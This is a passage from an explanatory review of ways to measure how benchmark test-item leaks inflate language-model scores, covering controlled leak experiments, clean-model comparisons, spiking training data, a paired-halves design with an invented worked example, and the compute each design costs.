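The size of the effects is also hard to interpret. A model that recalled every fact would gain 75 points. The observed gains of 3.22 to 10.66 points are consistent with a model that recalled 4% to 14% of the facts and guessed the rest. Singh ran the adapters at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, which presumably means less than half their trained strength, and used temperatures of 0.7 to 1.8. Different settings would probably have given different effects, so the results show that exposure can raise a score but not how much a typical leak would raise it.

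The second adapter made little difference on these tasks. The original models also scored about 25%, so a before-and-after comparison on the exposed tasks would have given gains of 3.0 to 11.0 points, almost the same as τ. The second adapter would matter much more on an ordinary benchmark, where training on some items also improves scores on others.

LeakScale starts from chance accuracy, so it does not show how exposure combines with existing ability. It also tests only LoRA fine-tuning, with no later training in which the model might forget. Singh trained each adapter only once, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

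### A clean model with equal training

A simpler design trains one model with the leaked items and another on the same number of examples without them. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, used this design to test a method for reducing the effect of leaked items when a model answers questions. To find out what each model would have scored without the leak, they fine-tuned one version on general instructions mixed with leaked benchmark items and a clean version on general instructions alone.

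The table shows how many points higher the contaminated version scored than the clean one when each leaked item appeared three times in training. "Other items" are questions from the same benchmark that neither version trained on.

| Model | TruthfulQA, leaked items | TruthfulQA, other items | MMLU, leaked items | MMLU, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 59.2 | 44.1 | 6.9 |
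| Qwen2.5 | 42.1 | 31.3 | 23.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 12.0 |

On TruthfulQA, most of the contaminated version's advantage also appeared on items that had not leaked. The clean version had as much training but none on TruthfulQA questions, so the comparison still includes the effect of learning the task. Chai and colleagues count the gain on unleaked items as a form of contamination. Measuring memorisation would also require training the clean version on fresh items, like those Palavalli and colleagues used.

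Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned small models on 1,200 examples each. The control group was trained on arithmetic problems unrelated to the test items, and another group was trained on the same kind of problems with some of the test items mixed in. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording of the test than on rewritten versions. This difference captures only memorisation that depends on wording.

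This experiment used ten random seeds for every run. For SmolLM2-360M, training on the test items raised the advantage by 2.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4). For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average increase was 4.3 points (95% interval −1.8 to 10.4), but three of the ten seeds showed no increase. A researcher who had trained Qwen only once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. LeakScale's results probably vary less between seeds, because it has 1,024 tasks per domain and this experiment had 120 items, but confirming that would require running it with more seeds.

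#### When the before-and-after gain misses a leak

In a later experiment, Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 GSM8K questions to each of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 100 they had not leaked. On average over four seeds, the leak raised accuracy on the leaked questions by 25 points relative to the unleaked ones. It also raised accuracy by 19 points on rewritten versions of the leaked questions that the models had never seen, so rewording a benchmark may preserve much of a leak's effect.

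A before-and-after gain can be misleading, as it would have been for OLMo-2-1B. The leak's average effect on this model was 46 points, the largest of the four models. But in one run, fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on the unleaked questions by 34 points, so the raw gain on the leaked questions would have been small and the model would have looked resistant. Much of the 46-point effect came from accuracy not falling on the leaked questions as it did on the unleaked ones, which is still an effect of exposure.

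A leak can also fail to raise accuracy because of its format. When Opoku and Banahene leaked questions from ARC with the letter of the correct option, accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. Their scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer texts and never showed the model any letters. When they leaked the answer texts instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to unleaked questions. They had decided in advance that the experiment would count only if the leak raised accuracy on the trained wording by at least 5 points. Without that rule, the failed run might have looked like evidence of resistance.

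#### Apparent effects without any exposure

Comparison with a clean model can also reveal a false effect. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained a small model on leaked SQuAD items with five seeds, and for each seed they trained a clean copy on the same background text for the same number of steps. They measured signs of memorisation in the probabilities the model gave to each text, rather than accuracy.

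Leaking only the answers had an estimated effect of −0.01 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.01 for leaking exact copies of the questions and answers. In the answers-only test, the exposed items differed from the held-out ones by 0.19 in the contaminated model, but they differed by about as much in the clean copies of the model. Comparing the two groups of items within the contaminated model alone would have wrongly suggested that leaking the answers had an effect.

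### Spiking the training data

The experiments above measure the effect of a leak that researchers create after a model's original training. A developer may instead want to know how much accidental leaks have inflated a finished model's score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers insert a few randomly chosen test items into the training data a known number of times and keep others out.

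The developer inserts some benchmark items into the training data and holds out others, so it knows which of them the model saw. For each one, the developer computes a memorisation signal, such as a score based on the probabilities of the least likely words. It compares the signals of the two groups to learn how to convert a signal into a probability of contamination. The developer can then apply this conversion to the rest of the benchmark, where nobody knows which items leaked.

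The most complete version of the method also estimates whether the model would have answered each item correctly without a leak, using another model's confidence as a guide to difficulty. The corrected score is

(1/n) × Σ [c_i q_i + (1 − c_i) y_i],

where c_i is the probability that item i leaked, q_i is the estimated probability of a correct answer without the leak, and y_i is 1 if the model actually answered correctly and 0 if not. Suppose the model gets an item right, but the item has a 90% chance of having leaked and the model would otherwise have had a 40% chance of answering it. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

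To test the correction, Wei and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model from *Hubble* that had trained on inserted test items. They took the score of its clean counterpart as the correct score. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of which had leaked. The table gives the typical error on MMLU, in percentage points. The simpler correction in the middle column only gives less weight to items that probably leaked.

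| Leaked items | No correction | Less weight to likely leaks | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full correction works well when many copies of random items have leaked. With a single copy there is little to correct, and the method adds slightly more error than it removes. The correction does much worse when the leaked items are unusually easy or hard. If they are easy, the model would have answered them correctly anyway, and the correction wrongly lowers its score. Accidental leaks are unlikely to be random, since people copy and discuss some questions more than others. The good results for random leaks may therefore overstate how well the correction works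 on accidental ones.

The simulation was also easier than a real case. All the leaks were exact copies, and Wei and colleagues used the clean model's answers for items that had not leaked, which removed the ordinary differences between two training runs.

About ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the memorisation signal, but estimating how the model would have answered without a leak took several hundred. The inserted text does not have to come from the benchmark. With heavy random leaks on MMLU, a version of the simpler correction had an error of 5.5 points when calibrated on Wikipedia passages and 4.7 points when calibrated on MMLU.

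### One benchmark, three answers

The following example uses invented scores. A benchmark has 1,000 test items and a training split of 3,000. Before fine-tuning, model X answers 600 of the test items correctly.

To measure the test-only gain, δ1, a researcher fine-tunes X on all 1,000 test items. X then answers 920 of them correctly, so δ1 is 92 − 60 = 32 points.

To measure the added-test gain, δ2, the researcher fine-tunes one copy of the model on the training split and another on both the training and test splits. The first copy answers 780 questions correctly (78%) and the second answers 900 (90%), so δ2 is 90 − 78 = 12 points.

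In a paired-halves design like LeakScale's, the researcher randomly splits the test into halves A and B, fine-tunes one copy of the model on each half, and scores both copies on the whole test.

| | Correct in half A (of 500) | Correct in half B (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 455 | 365 |
| Copy trained on B | 355 | 445 |

The copies answer 455 + 445 = 900 items correctly (90%) with exposure and 355 + 365 = 720 (72%) without it. The effect of exposure is therefore 18 percentage points.

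The three results differ because they start from different scores. δ1 starts from 60%, so it includes both the effect of exposure and the 12 points that X gained on items it had not seen. (The remaining 2 points come from training on the whole test instead of half.) δ2 starts from 78% because X had learned more of the task from the larger training split, which left fewer wrong answers for memorisation to correct.

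Now suppose the researcher tests model Y, which has already practised this kind of question.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | 60 | 74 |
| Test-only gain (δ1) | 32 | 21 |
| Added-test gain (δ2) | 12 | 14 |
| Paired halves, without exposure | 72 | 75 |
| Paired halves, with exposure | 90 | 95 |
| Effect of exposure | 18 | 20 |

The paired halves show almost no difference between X and Y, and with 1,000 items a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Y looks much more resistant by δ1 mostly because X had more of the task left to learn.

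Prior exposure and the ceiling can still distort all three results. LeakScale avoids prior exposure by using new private facts, but a researcher studying an existing benchmark cannot replace its questions.

### What each design costs

| Design | Training needed for each model | Main additional requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Test-only gain | One fine-tuning run | Test answers |
| Added-test gain | Two runs | A training split |
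| Paired halves | Two runs, each on half the test | Test answers |
| Equally trained clean model | Two runs | Similar questions from outside the test |
| LeakScale | Two runs per domain | New tasks with private facts |
| Spiking | Almost none beyond the original training | Control of the training data |
| Two full pre-training runs | A second pre-training run | A very large computing budget |

Anyone who can fine-tune a model and has the test answers can use paired halves. With the same number of passes, two runs on half the test take about as much training as one run on all of it, so the design needs little more computing than measuring δ1, mainly to score two copies of the model. Five seeds would mean ten short runs, which is feasible for small models. Opoku and Banahene did all their experiments in free computing sessions on Kaggle, a data-science website.

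LeakScale's own version takes more computation. Each adapter was trained on between 170,000 and 394,000 examples, only 8% to 19% of which were the private facts, and the whole experiment required 589,824 answers. A researcher who used paired halves on an existing benchmark would not need most of this.

Studying leaks during pre-training takes far more compute. Each comparison in *Hubble* needs two full pre-training runs of up to 500 billion tokens each. *Train Once, Answer All* still requires pre-training a model, but it reduces the compute per experiment by running several in the same run. Its contamination experiment spread 17,000 test questions through the training data at four levels of repetition and held out another 10,000.

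Spiking adds little to an already planned pre-training run. All the text inserted into *Hubble*, including books and biographies as well as test items, made up 0.016% of the larger training set, and general performance did not suffer. But the developer has to insert the items before or during training, so outsiders cannot apply the method to a finished model on their own. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers release their spiked data to auditors. To measure the study's memorisation signals, an auditor would also need the probability the model assigns to each token.
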